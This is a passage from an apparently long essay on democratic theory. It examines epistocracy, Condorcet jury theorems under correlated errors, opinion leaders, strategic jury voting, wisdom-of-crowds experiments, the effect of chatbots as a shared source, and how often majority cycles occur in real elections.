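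Ingham and Wiens argue that nobody has ruled this out, and that epistocrats therefore have no good reason to expect better voters. They don't claim that it usually happens. A simulated oracle could correct for race or income, but social circles and moral attitudes are harder to measure. To check whether informed people vote better, a researcher would need to know which option was best, and that is usually what voters disagree about.

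### Who would control the test

The political theorist Samuel Bagg grants that most voters know little about policy and thinks that epistemic democrats have been losing the argument so far. He defends equal votes because they make it harder for people in power to stay there. In *The Power of the Multitude*, he points out that a party with a narrow majority could choose a voting qualification that suited its own supporters, win more easily, and then adjust the qualification again. This would be like gerrymandering, except that the party would be choosing who could vote. In the American South, officials gave black citizens literacy tests designed to be nearly impossible to pass and exempted most white citizens. Even an honest test might lead parties to compete at coaching their supporters, which would give rich donors more influence.

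According to Bagg, equal votes restrain politicians even if voters have only a vague idea of what the government does. Politicians who might lose the next election have a reason to avoid outraging any large group, and to respect limits on power that they may soon want their opponents to respect. Members of a group don't need to understand tax policy to benefit from this, because they can follow leaders who do. Brennan himself accepts that taking the vote away from all black Americans would help others exploit them. Bagg replies that votes must protect people's interests to some extent, whatever those people would score on a test.

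This is a strong argument against letting politicians set a test, but a weaker one against a small, fixed departure from equality. British elections remained competitive while some graduates had a second vote. Bagg most fears a rule that incumbents can keep adjusting. A fixed bonus for graduates would be harder to abuse, though it would also do less to improve decisions. López-Guerra's lottery avoids part of the danger because politicians can't choose who is drawn, but someone would still have to write the training course.

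## Whether real voters are competent and independent enough

Bagg's defence of equal votes works even if voters are poor judges, but the jury theorem applies only if voters do better than chance and make independent errors. Caplan's survey casts doubt on how well people judge economic questions. Independence is even less plausible, because people who never speak to one another can make the same mistake for the same reason.

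### What shared evidence does to a crowd

Suppose the villagers vote on whether the riverbank will hold, and all of them rely on the same published survey. Such surveys are sound four times out of five. Each voter is right with probability 0.7 if the survey is sound and 0.3 if it is misleading. Apart from the survey's influence, the voters' judgments are independent.

| Number of voters | Survey sound | Survey misleading | Overall |
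|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.700 | 0.300 | 0.620 |
| 3 | 0.784 | 0.216 | 0.670 |
| 11 | 0.922 | 0.078 | 0.753 |
| 101 | above 0.999 | below 0.001 | 0.800 |

In this example, no crowd can be right more than 80% of the time. By contrast, if 1,001 voters were each right 62% of the time and made independent errors, their majority would almost never be wrong. Larger groups of villagers still do better on average, but only because they do better when the survey is sound. When it is misleading, one villager has a 30% chance of being right, while a group of eleven has only an 8% chance.

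### How many voters a crowd is worth

The same limit appears when people estimate a number. Suppose n people each make an estimate with variance σ², and any two people's errors have a correlation of ρ. The variance of their average is then

σ² × [1 + (n − 1)ρ] / n

If ρ is zero, this is σ²/n, which shrinks towards zero as the group grows, but if ρ is positive, it never falls below ρσ². The group's average is as precise as the average of n / [1 + (n − 1)ρ] independent people, which statisticians call the effective number. When ρ is positive, this number stays below 1/ρ however large the group is.

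| Number of people | ρ = 0.01 | ρ = 0.1 | ρ = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 9.2 | 5.3 | 2.7 |
| 100 | 50 | 9.2 | 3.3 |
| 1,000 | 91 | 9.9 | 3.3 |
| 1,000,000 | 100 | 10 | 3.3 |

In the survey example, the correlation between two voters' errors is about 0.11, so even a huge crowd does about as well as nine independent voters. If each of those nine is right 62% of the time, their majority is right 77% of the time, close to the 80% limit.

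The effective number is a less reliable guide to votes than to averages. Braha and de Aguiar (2026), in *Majority Correctness in Social Networks*, cite work by Serguei Kaniovski showing that voters' competence and correlation don't determine how often their majority is right. Suppose voters are right 78% of the time on half of all questions and 46% of the time on the other half. Their average competence and correlation are again 62% and 0.11, but the majority of a huge crowd would be right only half the time. If they were right 88% of the time on 28% of questions and 52% of the time on the rest, both figures would be almost unchanged, but the majority would nearly always be right. A large crowd's accuracy depends mostly on the share of questions on which its members do worse than chance.

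### Why competence and independence conflict

Keeping voters apart does not make them independent. Dietrich and Spiekermann imagine a government in late 2007 that asks many economists whether a recession is coming and prevents them from talking to one another. The economists have still read the same figures, which make the banks look healthier than they are, and they interpret them with the same theories. Even weather that gives everyone a headache could make their errors coincide. Because of these common causes, if one economist is wrong, the others are more likely to be wrong too.

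We could restore independence by considering only cases in which all the common causes are the same. Once we know what the figures looked like, we can learn nothing more about one economist's error from another's. But then we can no longer assume that the economists are competent, because in some of these cases the figures are misleading. Dietrich and Spiekermann's survey of jury theorems gives the example of an innocent defendant who looks exactly like the murderer on a security camera. Most jurors would get that case wrong, however good they are in general.

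Condorcet's theorem requires voters to be right more often than not and their errors to be independent, both over the same set of cases. Across all cases, voters are plausibly right more often than not, but their errors are not independent. Within cases that share the same evidence, their errors may be independent, but voters may do worse than chance. Dietrich and Spiekermann conclude that Condorcet's assumptions cannot be justified together, and that the idea of an infallible crowd comes from assuming they can.

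### Fallible crowds that still beat small groups

Dietrich and Spiekermann's own theorem replaces the assumption that voters always do better than chance with the assumption that their competence tends to exceed one half. This means that voters are at least as likely to face a question on which their competence is 0.7 as one on which it is 0.3, and the same holds for every pair of values equally far above and below one half. A voter's competence on a question is defined as the probability of being right given the evidence and every other common cause. The theorem also assumes that voters' errors are independent once the evidence and other common causes are fixed, and that all voters are equally competent on any given question.

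Under these assumptions, a larger group is at least as reliable as a smaller one, averaged over all questions. As the group grows, its reliability approaches the share of questions on which voters do better than chance, plus half the share on which they do exactly as well as chance. In the survey example, this limit is 80%.

Without the assumption about pairs, larger groups can do worse. Dietrich and Spiekermann describe voters who are right 99% of the time on easy questions and 49% of the time on difficult ones, with both kinds equally common. A single voter is right 74% of the time. That falls to 71% for a group of 101, 63% for a group of 1,001 and 51% for a group of 10,001, because larger groups are more likely to get the difficult questions wrong.

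I think this case is closer to politics than Dietrich and Spiekermann allow. Competence probably tends to exceed one half over all the yes-or-no questions people might face, but the questions that reach a ballot are mostly ones on which people disagree, often because the evidence is hard to interpret. Voters may lean slightly the wrong way on many of these. Checking this would require political questions with known answers, and people dispute the answers to most political questions.

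Their theorem does give education and discussion a clear purpose, because anything that helps people see through misleading evidence makes a fallible crowd more reliable. If the villagers learned to spot half of the misleading surveys and judged those cases as accurately as the sound ones, a large crowd would be right 90% of the time instead of 80%. If huge crowds were infallible, they would not need to be informed, and discussion could only do harm by making voters less independent.

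### Discussion

In *Deliberation and the wisdom of crowds*, published in 2025, Dietrich and Spiekermann identify three ways in which voting without discussion wastes evidence:

- It counts widespread evidence too often. If everyone has heard the same rumour that the riverbank is weak, and three villagers each know of a different test that found it strong, the rumour affects every vote and each test affects only one.
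- It ignores differences in how much people know. A geologist with ten test results has one vote, and so does a neighbour with none.
- It misses evidence that matters only in combination. If Boris knows that the bank is clay and Clara knows that the river will soak it, neither of them may see the danger.

Discussion usually reduces these problems, but Dietrich and Spiekermann find four kinds of exception, in which discussion makes the majority less reliable because it leads people to count widespread evidence even more often. They recommend that people share a lot of evidence and do so neutrally, though not everyone needs to share equally.

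People who want to win an argument are unlikely to share evidence neutrally. *You All Need to Hear This* (2026) models jurors who selectively share evidence to persuade others of what they sincerely believe. A juror who has seen more evidence for the wrong side will spread that evidence. Under some conditions, a few rounds of this still produce a wise crowd. In the paper's simulations, the result depended on how varied the jurors' evidence was at the start, which in turn depended on how they had obtained it.

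### Opinion leaders and networks

Discussion can also spread opinions without the evidence behind them. In a model that Philip Boland and colleagues published in 1989, each voter follows an opinion leader with some fixed probability and otherwise judges independently. Suppose the leader is right 60% of the time, and so are voters who judge independently. When the leader is wrong, a voter can be right only by judging independently and correctly. If voters follow the leader more than one-sixth of the time, the chance of this falls below one half, and the majority of a large group will almost certainly be wrong whenever the leader is. The group is then right about 60% of the time, no more often than one person.

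Karge (2026), in *Bridging Dependence*, calculates how much correlation an opinion leader creates between votes. If the leader is as competent as the voters, the correlation is the square of the probability that a voter follows him. If that probability is one-sixth, the correlation is only 0.028. With voters this weak, any higher correlation removes the whole advantage of a large electorate, though a pollster might well dismiss a correlation as small as 0.028.

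Karge also uses a version of the condition that covers more than two options. A large group is still nearly certain to be right if each voter's probability of following the leader is below d/(1 + d), where d is how much voters' private judgments favor the right option over any wrong one, on average. With two options and voters who are right 60% of the time, d is 0.2 and the limit is again one-sixth.

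Voters may also copy one another. In Braha and de Aguiar's 2025 model, a few committed leaders never change their minds, and everyone else repeatedly copies people they meet at random. If three of five leaders are right, each ordinary voter ends up right 60% of the time, and the majority of a huge electorate is right 69% of the time. If 30 of 50 leaders are right, the majority is right about 92% of the time. If voters consulted only the leaders, the majority would almost certainly be right in both cases. Copying makes the electorate less reliable because a run of chance meetings can move its opinion away from the split among the leaders.

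In their 2026 paper, Braha and de Aguiar add voters who sometimes do the opposite of whoever they consult. If people do this 5% of the time and there are still five leaders, each of 1,000 voters is right only 50.4% of the time. As the electorate grows, the majority becomes no better than a coin toss, but only if the number of leaders stays the same, so that voters hardly ever consult one.

Braha and de Aguiar also simulated 501 voters with about eight contacts each. Majorities were less reliable when a few people had very many contacts, because they acted as extra opinion leaders. Majorities were more reliable when people mostly talked to their neighbours, because errors then stayed local. But on every network, voters did worse than they would have by consulting only the leaders.

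These results apply more to imitation than to discussion. The voters in these models have no evidence of their own and never give reasons, so they can't learn anything by talking to one another. The models show how much harm copying can do when it brings no new information. Real conversations presumably include both copying and some exchange of evidence or reasons.

### Voting against one's own evidence

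Jury theorems also assume that people vote for the option they believe is correct. David Austen-Smith and Jeffrey Banks showed in *Information Aggregation, Rationality, and the Condorcet Jury Theorem* (1996) that voting this way can be irrational even when everyone wants the correct result.

A vote matters only when it changes the outcome. Suppose eleven jurors decide by majority, and one of them has private evidence of guilt. Her vote matters only if the other ten split five to five. If they are voting on their own evidence, there are then six pieces of evidence for guilt and five against. That is too weak to justify a conviction, so she should vote to acquit. If every juror reasons like this, they will acquit a defendant even when all eleven have evidence of his guilt.

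The problem is worse when a conviction must be unanimous. In *Convicting the Innocent* (1998), Timothy Feddersen and Wolfgang Pesendorfer considered a juror whose evidence suggests innocence. His vote matters only if everyone else votes to convict. Suppose there are twelve jurors, each piece of evidence is right 70% of the time, and guilt and innocence seemed equally likely beforehand. If the other eleven vote sincerely and all vote to convict, the odds of guilt are nearly 4,800 to 1 even counting his own evidence, so he should vote to convict.

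Not all jurors can reason this way, because each would then learn nothing from the others' votes. In the equilibrium, assuming that jurors want to convict whenever guilt is more likely than innocence, those with evidence of innocence vote to convict about 82% of the time. The jury convicts an innocent defendant 21% of the time and acquits a guilty one 48% of the time. Eleven such jurors voting sincerely and deciding by simple majority would make each mistake only 8% of the time.

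Feddersen and Pesendorfer proved that when jurors vote strategically and must be unanimous, the chance of convicting an innocent defendant does not approach zero as the jury grows. Under a simple majority or any fixed supermajority short of unanimity, it does, even with strategic voters. Strategic voting is therefore a serious argument against requiring unanimity, but a weak one against large electorates.

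In *An Experimental Study of Jury Decision Rules* (2000), Serena Guarnaschelli, Richard McKelvey and Thomas Palfrey tested the theory with students. Each group had to identify which of two jars it had. One jar held seven red balls and three blue, and the other held three red and seven blue. Each member privately saw one ball and then voted. In some sessions, a group could choose "red" only if it was unanimous, so a vote for red was like a vote to convict. The theory predicts that people who see a blue ball will vote for red 31% of the time in groups of three and 65% of the time in groups of six. The students' actual rates were about 36% and 48%.

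Many people therefore vote against their own evidence, roughly as the theory predicts. But groups mistakenly chose red less often under unanimity than under majority rule, contrary to what Feddersen and Pesendorfer had led people to expect. In a group of six, the difference between 65% and 48% cuts the chance of a mistaken unanimous vote for red from 19% to 7% or less.

People probably do not reason like this in national elections. Dietrich and Spiekermann point out that the chance of casting the deciding vote is so small that even a slight wish to vote honestly will outweigh it. Many voters may also never think of the argument.

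### Experiments on crowds

The best-known evidence for wise crowds comes from a competition at a livestock fair to guess the weight of an ox. The statistician Francis Galton published an analysis of about 800 entries in 1907. *Collective intelligence through aggregation* (Dietrich and List, 2026) gives the median guess as 1,207 pounds and the true weight as 1,198 pounds, an error of 0.75%. *(Failure of the) Wisdom of the crowds in an endogenous opinion dynamics* (2013) notes that Galton took this as a sign that democracy may work.

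A crowd's average always beats its average member if we measure errors by their squares, so this result is less impressive than it sounds. The squared error of the average equals the members' average squared error minus the variance of their guesses. If three people guess 130, 150 and 170 when the answer is 100, the squared error of their average is smaller than their average squared error, but their average is still 50% too high. Galton's crowd was remarkable because it came so close to the ox's true weight, but we can't tell from one ox how often crowds do this.

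Camelia Simoiu and colleagues tested this on a much larger scale in *Studying the "Wisdom of Crowds" at Scale* (2019). Nearly 2,000 people gave more than 500,000 answers to 1,000 questions in 50 subject areas. Crowds did better than the average individual overall, but their advantage varied widely between questions. Their main strength was consistency. A person who did well on one question often did badly on the next, so crowds did much better than individuals over a whole set of questions. Showing people others' answers sometimes led them to herd, which made the crowd's answers worse.

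Jan Lorenz and colleagues studied herding more closely in *How social influence can undermine the wisdom of crowd effect* (2011). They asked 144 students factual questions about Switzerland, such as its population density, and let them revise each answer four times. Some saw the average of the others' guesses, some saw every guess, and some saw none. Students who saw other people's guesses gave more similar answers and became more confident, but the crowd's answer did not become more accurate, so their agreement was a misleading sign of accuracy.

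A group's accuracy seems to depend on who influences whom. In *Network dynamics of social influence in the wisdom of crowds* (2017), Joshua Becker, Devon Brackbill and Damon Centola put 1,360 people into groups of 40 to estimate quantities such as the number of sweets in a jar. In some groups, everyone had the same number of contacts, and the average guess became more accurate after people saw their contacts' guesses, because those who had started with better guesses revised them less. In other groups, one central person was connected to everyone, and the average moved towards that person's guess, whether or not this made it more accurate. These results are good experimental support for the models of opinion leaders.

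In *Aggregated knowledge from a small number of debates outperforms the wisdom of large crowds* (2018), Joaquin Navajas and colleagues let people talk instead of just showing them numbers. They asked 5,180 people at a live event general-knowledge questions, such as the height of the Eiffel Tower. People answered alone, agreed on answers in groups of five, and then answered alone again. The average of four groups' answers was more accurate than the average of thousands of individual first guesses. Members of each group could share what they knew, and because the groups were separate, one group's mistake couldn't spread to the rest. In a 2025 preprint, *Collective problem decomposition drives the wisdom of deliberative crowds*, some of the same researchers attribute such gains to groups breaking a problem into parts. To guess the height of an office block, for example, a group might estimate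 the height of one floor and the number of floors.

These experiments suggest that independence matters less than epistemic democrats once feared, as long as people exchange reasons in small groups and nobody dominates. They don't show that the same is true in a real campaign, where a few politicians and broadcasters reach almost everyone.

### From guessing a weight to choosing a policy

Galton's crowd estimated a quantity, while an electorate usually chooses between options. The median connects the two. Dietrich and List point out that, with an odd number of people, it is the only value that one majority considers not too high and another considers not too low. If people had voted on whether the ox weighed more than some limit, the majority would have been right whenever the median guess was on the same side of the limit as the true weight. But if Galton had asked whether the ox weighed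 more than 1,200 pounds, most of his crowd would have wrongly said yes. So a crowd can estimate very well and still choose the wrong option when the true value is close to the limit.

Many policies also depend on several estimates that must fit together. In an example from Dietrich and List, three experts estimate a country's output per worker, its number of workers and its total output. Each expert's figures are consistent. But the median estimates are €106,000 per worker, 26 million workers and a total of €2,900 billion, while the first two figures imply a total of €2,756 billion. A government that adopted all three medians would be planning with inconsistent figures. The discursive dilemma therefore arises with numerical estimates as well as yes-or-no answers.

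Perhaps the biggest difference is that the people at the fair could win a prize and nobody was campaigning to mislead them, while voters have little to gain from being right and parties spend heavily on pushing their errors in one direction. Some evidence is still encouraging. In *The wisdom of partisan crowds* (2019), Becker, Ethan Porter and Centola asked Americans factual questions that the parties' supporters tend to answer differently. After people saw estimates from others in their own party, each party's estimates became more accurate and the parties moved closer together. But all these questions had known numerical answers, so the study doesn't show that partisans would agree on what to do about the facts or judge an untried policy well.

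### Chatbots as a common cause

AI chatbots could become a powerful new common cause, because millions of people can ask the same few systems the same question. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025), Elliot Kim and colleagues compared more than 350 of the models on which chatbots are built. On one set of test questions, two models that both answered wrongly gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time. More accurate models made especially similar errors, even when they came from different companies. The answers of several chatbots are therefore less independent than they seem.

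Chatbots can also change what people think. In *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views* (2023), Maurice Jakesch and colleagues asked 1,506 people to write about whether social media is good for society. Some used a writing assistant that the researchers had set up to favour one side, and their posts and their answers to a later survey shifted towards that side. This shows that one assistant can push many people in the same direction, but not that ordinary use of chatbots has made the public's opinions more alike.

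Such a source could make the electorate less accurate even if it made every voter more accurate. Suppose voters are right 60% of the time and their errors are independent, so the majority of a large electorate is almost always right. Each voter then starts following a chatbot that is right 80% of the time on half of all questions. Each voter is now right 70% of the time, but when the chatbot is wrong, only 30% of voters are right. The majority is therefore right only when the chatbot is, which is 80% of the time.

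But real voters are not independent to begin with. If they would lean slightly toward the wrong answer without a chatbot, each being right 45% of the time, the majority of a large electorate would almost always be wrong. Following the same chatbot on half of all questions would make the majority right 80% of the time. Whether a chatbot helps an electorate therefore depends on the errors voters would have shared without it.

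## How often majority preferences go in circles

Shared errors can lead a majority to the wrong option, and a majority cycle leaves no clear majority choice. Researchers have found cycles to be much rarer in real ballots and surveys than mathematicians have calculated they would be by chance.

### What chance alone would produce

The usual baseline assumes that each voter is equally likely to hold any ranking. With three voters and three options, there are 6 × 6 × 6 = 216 equally likely profiles, and 12 of them (5.6%) produce a cycle. In a very large electorate, the probability is

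1/4 − (3/2π) × arcsin(1/3) ≈ 0.088

The first term is the chance of a circle if three separate coin tosses decided the three head-to-head votes, since two of the eight possible results go in a circle. The second term lowers the figure because the votes are connected. Anyone who prefers A to B and B to C must also prefer A to C. The chance that there is no Condorcet winner rises with the number of options, to about 25% with five and 49% with ten. *An Analysis of Random Elections with Large Numbers of Voters* (2020) is one of many papers on these probabilities.

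Real voters don't choose rankings at random, and this can make cycles much rarer or much more common. Suppose 1% of a million voters all rank A first, B second and C third, and the rest rank at random. A's expected lead over B is then 10,000 votes, while chance typically shifts it by only about 1,000. The same is true of B's lead over C and A's lead over C, so a cycle is practically impossible. If instead 17% of voters hold each of the rankings ABC, BCA and CAB, and the rest divide equally among the other three, then A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, each by about 50.3% to 49.7%. Politicians may help create such a pattern, because a party losing on one issue has a reason to raise another that splits the winning side.

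### Why one shared line prevents cycles

In 1948, Duncan Black published the best-known reason to expect few cycles. Rankings are single-peaked if the options fit on one shared line and each voter likes an option less the further it lies from their favourite. Suppose five villagers must agree how much to spend on a bridge, and their favourite budgets are £20,000, £30,000, £50,000, £80,000 and £200,000. The middle favourite, £50,000, beats every other budget. The villagers who want £20,000, £30,000 and £50,000 prefer it to anything higher, and those who want £50,000, £80,000 and £200,000 prefer it to anything lower. This is an example of Black's median voter theorem. The average of the five favourites, £76,000, would lose to £50,000 by three votes to two. The villager who wants £200,000 would gain nothing by asking for £500,000, because the middle favourite would still be £50,000.

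The earlier choice between banning a technology, licensing it and leaving it free shows how the shared line rules out a cycle. If licensing lies in the middle, nobody with single-peaked preferences ranks it last, so anyone who prefers a ban to licensing ranks the ban first. If a majority prefers a ban to licensing, that majority also prefers a ban to leaving the technology free. The same argument works from the other end of the line. The cycle arose only because the libertarians ranked licensing last. Putting either of the other options in the middle would not have helped, because each option was some group's last choice.

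A second dimension removes this guarantee. Suppose Ana, Boris and Clara must choose both the width of the bridge and its location. Their favourite plans are three points on a chart, joined by lines to form a triangle. Moving a plan straight towards the line through Ana's and Boris's points brings it closer to both their favourites, so both will vote for the change. The same is true of the other two pairs and their lines. No plan lies on all three lines, so a majority can always find a plan it prefers to the existing one.

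### Counting cycles

In *On the empirical relevance of Condorcet's paradox*, Van Deemen (2014) reviewed evidence from 265 elections, found 25 cycles (9.4%), and judged the paradox's practical importance "still unsettled". That rate is probably too high for national elections, because it includes small groups and researchers have more reason to publish a case in which they found a cycle.

Most elections don't record voters' full rankings, so researchers often reconstruct them from surveys. The psychologist Michel Regenwetter and colleagues argued in 2002 for using preferences like those found in surveys of real voters rather than distributions that theorists had assumed. They also warned that majorities in a sample may differ from those in the population. Their later book, *Behavioral Social Choice* (2006), used national election surveys from the United States, France and Germany and found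 hardly any sign of cycles.

In the largest study of national elections, *On the prevalence of Condorcet's paradox*, Barbaro and Kurella (2025) took surveys in which about 424,000 people rated parties or candidates on an 11-point scale and converted each person's ratings into a ranking. Ranked-choice elections provide more direct evidence because voters rank candidates on the ballot itself. In *An Examination of Ranked Choice Voting in the United States, 2004-2022*, Graham-Squire and McCune (2023) studied elections in which no candidate won a majority of first choices. Todd and Volić (2026), in *BallotRank*, added ballots from Scotland and Australia and thousands of small online polls.

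| Study | Data | Number of cases | No Condorcet winner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Barbaro and Kurella | Surveys after national elections in 59 countries | 253 | 1 (0.4%) |
| Graham-Squire and McCune | US ranked-choice elections | 182 | 1 (0.5%) |
| Todd and Volić | US ranked-choice elections | 538 | 2 (0.4%) |
| Todd and Volić | Scottish local elections | 1,070 | 14 (1.3%) |
| Todd and Volić | Australian state and mayoral elections | 328 | 0 |
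| Todd and Volić | Online polls | 22,309 | about 5,900 (26%) |

The two American collections overlap, so they are not independent confirmations. The only cycle in Barbaro and Kurella's study, from Peru's 2011 presidential election, is also doubtful. When they reweighted the sample to correct for under-represented voters, the cycle disappeared and Alejandro Toledo beat every rival head-to-head.

Online polls look very different, partly because they are small. Those with a Condorcet winner had an average of 33 voters and nine options. In groups this small, tied votes can leave a poll without a Condorcet winner even when there is no cycle. Random rankings of nine options would leave a large electorate without a Condorcet winner about 45% of the time, so even in these polls voters' preferences share some structure. *Collecting, Classifying, Analyzing, and Using Real-World Elections* (2022) found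 a similar contrast in an archive that treats sports results and city rankings as elections. Overall, 86% of the elections had a Condorcet winner, but only 37% of those that ranked cities did. People can easily place most parties on a line from left to right, but it is hard to think of a similar line for cities.

Large electorates sometimes produce cycles. Kurrild-Klitgaard (2001), in *An Empirical Example of the Condorcet Paradox of Voting*, found one in a poll about whom Danish voters wanted as prime minister. McCune (2021), in *The Curious Case of the 2021 Minneapolis Ward 2 City Council Election*, identified the first known case in an American political election. Head to head, Yusra Arab beat Cam Gordon by 225 votes, Gordon beat Robin Worlobah by 73, and Worlobah beat Arab by 19. The city used instant-runoff voting, which repeatedly eliminates the candidate with the fewest first choices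 and transfers those votes to the voters' next choices. Gordon was eliminated, and Worlobah won. Young's method, which overrules the narrowest majority in a three-way cycle, would have elected Arab. Graham-Squire and McCune found that Arab would also have won if 80 of her supporters had ranked Gordon first and her second, because Worlobah would then have been eliminated instead of Gordon.

A year later, an Oakland school board election produced a second American cycle. In head-to-head comparisons, Mike Hutchinson beat Nick Resnick by 299 votes, Resnick beat Pecolia Manigo by 557, and Manigo beat Hutchinson by 46. Hutchinson won the seat, even though more voters preferred Manigo to him. *Ranked Choice Bedlam in a 2022 Oakland School Director Election* (2023) describes the race as the first documented case in which voters could rank every candidate, whereas Minneapolis voters could rank only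 three of their five.

### Why cycles are rare and narrow

Cycles can be rare even when voters' opinions don't fit neatly on one line. Barbaro and Kurella found that describing people's ratings of parties took three dimensions in about half of the elections they studied. But people still tended to give lower ratings to parties further from their own left–right position, which is enough to make cycles unlikely.

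Suppose 10% of voters rank licensing last, although it lies in the middle. One possible cycle requires a majority that prefers a ban to licensing and another that prefers leaving the technology free to a ban. Only voters with the ranking "free, ban, license" belong to both majorities, and they are at most 10% of the electorate. The two majorities therefore add up to at most 110%, so at least one is no larger than 55%. The same limit applies to a cycle in the other direction. If most voters share a rough ordering of the options, a cycle requires at least one close vote.

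Even close votes rarely produce a cycle. In Barbaro and Kurella's sample for the Dutch election of 2017, the centre-left party D66 beat the conservative VVD by only 342 to 327, and the VVD beat GroenLinks, a green party, by 376 to 368. Reversing both results would have created a cycle. But only 50 of the 938 people surveyed held the ranking that would help reverse both, with GroenLinks first, the VVD second and D66 last. To produce the cycle, a new sample would have to contain an unusual number of these people and few others who cancelled them out.

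Elections also compare only a few fixed candidates, whereas in the argument about Ana, Boris and Clara's triangle, the council can propose any plan on the chart. McCune and Wilson (2026), in *Can ranked-choice voting elect the least popular candidate?*, found a Condorcet winner in more than 99% of the three-candidate contests they studied. This held for both real and simulated elections, including two-dimensional simulations.

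### When the rule misses the winner

A Condorcet winner may exist and still lose. In August 2022, Alaska used instant-runoff voting in a special election for its seat in the House of Representatives. Mary Peltola, a Democrat, had 75,799 first choices. Sarah Palin and Nick Begich, both Republicans, had 58,974 and 53,810. Begich went out first, and Peltola then beat Palin by 91,277 to 86,044. But the ballots that Graham-Squire and McCune tabulated show that Begich would have beaten Palin by about 101,000 to 64,000 and Peltola by about 88,000 to 79,000. If 5,400 of the Palin supporters who ranked Begich second had stayed at home, Palin would have gone out first and Begich, whom they preferred to Peltola, would have won.

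McCune and Wilson call this pattern a "center squeeze". Rivals on either side take most of the first choices, so a candidate whom many people find acceptable can be eliminated early. In a three-candidate election, instant-runoff voting fails to elect the Condorcet winner only if that candidate has the fewest first choices. Graham-Squire and McCune studied 181 American elections with a Condorcet winner, and instant-runoff voting failed to elect that candidate in two of them, or 1.1%. The other was the 2009 mayoral election in Burlington, Vermont, which later stopped using the method. The risk may be higher elsewhere. In the simulations in *Are Condorcet and minimax voting systems the best?* (2018), the frequency of such failures varied greatly with the number of candidates and the number of dimensions that divided the voters.

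Other systems miss the Condorcet winner much more often. In Barbaro and Kurella's study, the Condorcet winner finished first in 79% of presidential elections. In parliamentary elections, the Condorcet-winning party became the largest party 68% of the time under plurality rules and 61% of the time under proportional representation. These figures come from national surveys, so some of the mismatches may reflect how districts turn votes into seats. Coalition talks correct many of the mismatches under proportional representation, where the Condorcet winner joined the government 89% of the time. The Borda rule came closest to head-to-head voting. Of the winners it would have chosen, 93.4% were Condorcet winners, though the people surveyed had no reason to manipulate it.

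### Riker's example from 1860

Riker relied on historical cases for which nobody has ranked ballots. One was the American presidential election of 1860. Abraham Lincoln won about 40% of the popular vote, Stephen Douglas 29%, John Breckinridge 18% and John Bell 13%. Riker estimated how each candidate's supporters would have ranked the others, and concluded that in two-way races Douglas would have beaten Lincoln, Lincoln would have beaten Bell, and Bell would have beaten Douglas.

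The last of these results depends on Lincoln's voters. Even if every Breckinridge supporter preferred Bell to Douglas, Bell would have needed nearly half of Lincoln's supporters to prefer him too in order to beat Douglas. Mackie argues that Lincoln's supporters would have favoured Douglas, because Bell was a slaveholder from Tennessee and Douglas had broken with the South over the attempt to admit Kansas as a slave state. If Mackie is right, Douglas was the Condorcet winner and there was no cycle. Mackie calls the case study erroneous and notes that Riker's closing argument relies heavily on it. In *Democracy Defended* (2003), Mackie re-examined the other published examples of cycles and concluded that almost all the claims were wrong.

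Mackie's correction is plausible, but he also had to infer voters' second choices. If he is right, Lincoln won even though a majority would have preferred Douglas, so the election would be another example, like Alaska's, of a voting rule that failed to elect the Condorcet winner.

### Brexit

In the 2016 British referendum, 51.9% of voters chose to leave the European Union, but the ballot didn't say what kind of relationship should replace membership. On 27 March 2019, members of parliament rejected all eight proposals put to a vote, which ranged from leaving without a deal to cancelling Brexit if no deal could be agreed in time. A proposal for a permanent customs union came closest, losing by fewer than ten votes. A proposal for a referendum to confirm any deal won more votes in favour, 268, but lost by 27.

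These results don't show that majority preferences formed a cycle, though people often take them as proof that no policy had majority support. MPs voted yes or no on each proposal and did not rank them. Suppose a third of MPs want to remain, a third want a customs union and a third want a clean break, and each votes only for their favourite. Every proposal fails by two to one. But if the remain and clean-break groups both prefer the customs union to each other's favourite, it would beat either alternative by two to one in a head-to-head vote. Parliament would then have a Condorcet winner and still reject it, because MPs never voted on one proposal against another.

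The public may also have had a Condorcet winner by then. In January 2019, the People's Vote campaign published a YouGov poll of more than 25,000 people, in which remaining in the EU beat both the government's deal and leaving with no deal in separate head-to-head questions. The campaign wanted another referendum and chose the questions, and opinion may have changed since 2016, so the poll doesn't show that the first result was wrong. But it suggests that "leave" had combined support for different policies that each had less support alone, as in Weale's invented example of the union.

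If preferences over Brexit had been single-peaked, with the government's deal between remaining and leaving with no deal, nobody would have ranked the deal last. But Dominic Raab, who had resigned as Brexit secretary over the deal, said it was worse than staying in the EU. Enough people with his view could have produced a cycle, but only if the votes had been close.

### Whether discussion creates a shared line

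The political theorists John Dryzek and Christian List proposed in 2003 that discussion could prevent cycles by helping people agree on what a choice is mainly about, while they still want opposite things. The villagers might agree, for example, that the choice of bridge is mainly about cost, even if some want to spend far more than others.

List, Robert Luskin, James Fishkin and Iain McLean tested this in *Deliberation, Single-Peakedness, and the Possibility of Meaningful Democracy* (2013). They used deliberative polls, in which a random sample of people read briefing materials, discuss an issue in small groups and question experts. Participants ranked the options before and after deliberating. For each set of rankings, the researchers measured the largest share of participants that a single line could fit. This share tended to rise after deliberation. It rose more on issues that had received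 less public attention, and among participants who seemed to have deliberated more effectively. Participants did not generally move closer to agreeing on the best option, so the rise was not just growing consensus.

A rise in this share makes a cycle harder to produce. If the proportion of voters who rank the middle option last falls from 20% to 10%, the smallest majority in any cycle can be at most 55%, down from 60%. But cycles among a few options were already rare, so the rise may prevent few of them in practice. The organisers also write the briefing materials and choose the options, which may suggest a particular line to participants. Outside an organised event, a campaigner could raise a new issue in discussion, such as whether the bridge would increase flooding, and make preferences less single-peaked.

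### Which of Riker's claims survive

The election data seriously weaken Riker's claim that cycles often make the popular will meaningless. When voters choose among a few well-known candidates or parties, majorities almost always prefer one of them to each of the others. A government that follows the popular will where it exists would therefore usually have one to follow. Ingham's objection still applies to the view that a result is legitimate only if it expresses the popular will, because his argument requires only that cycles be possible.

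Riker's point that the voting rule can decide the winner also still holds. Alaska's voters had a Condorcet winner who loses under both plurality voting and instant-runoff voting. This is a reason to choose voting rules more carefully, but it gives little support to the idea that voters lack coherent preferences.

We can learn much less from the evidence about who controls the options. Researchers can study only the candidates and policies that reach a ballot or a survey, and politicians may already have excluded the ones that would have caused a cycle. Some choices would produce cycles however similar the voters were. If Ana, Boris and Clara divide £100 by majority vote, for example, two of them can always gain by taking the third's share. Taxes and public spending often involve conflicts like this, and researchers can't tell from a ballot with five candidates how many majorities would form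 and dissolve if anyone could propose a new budget.

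## What happened where more people were given a say

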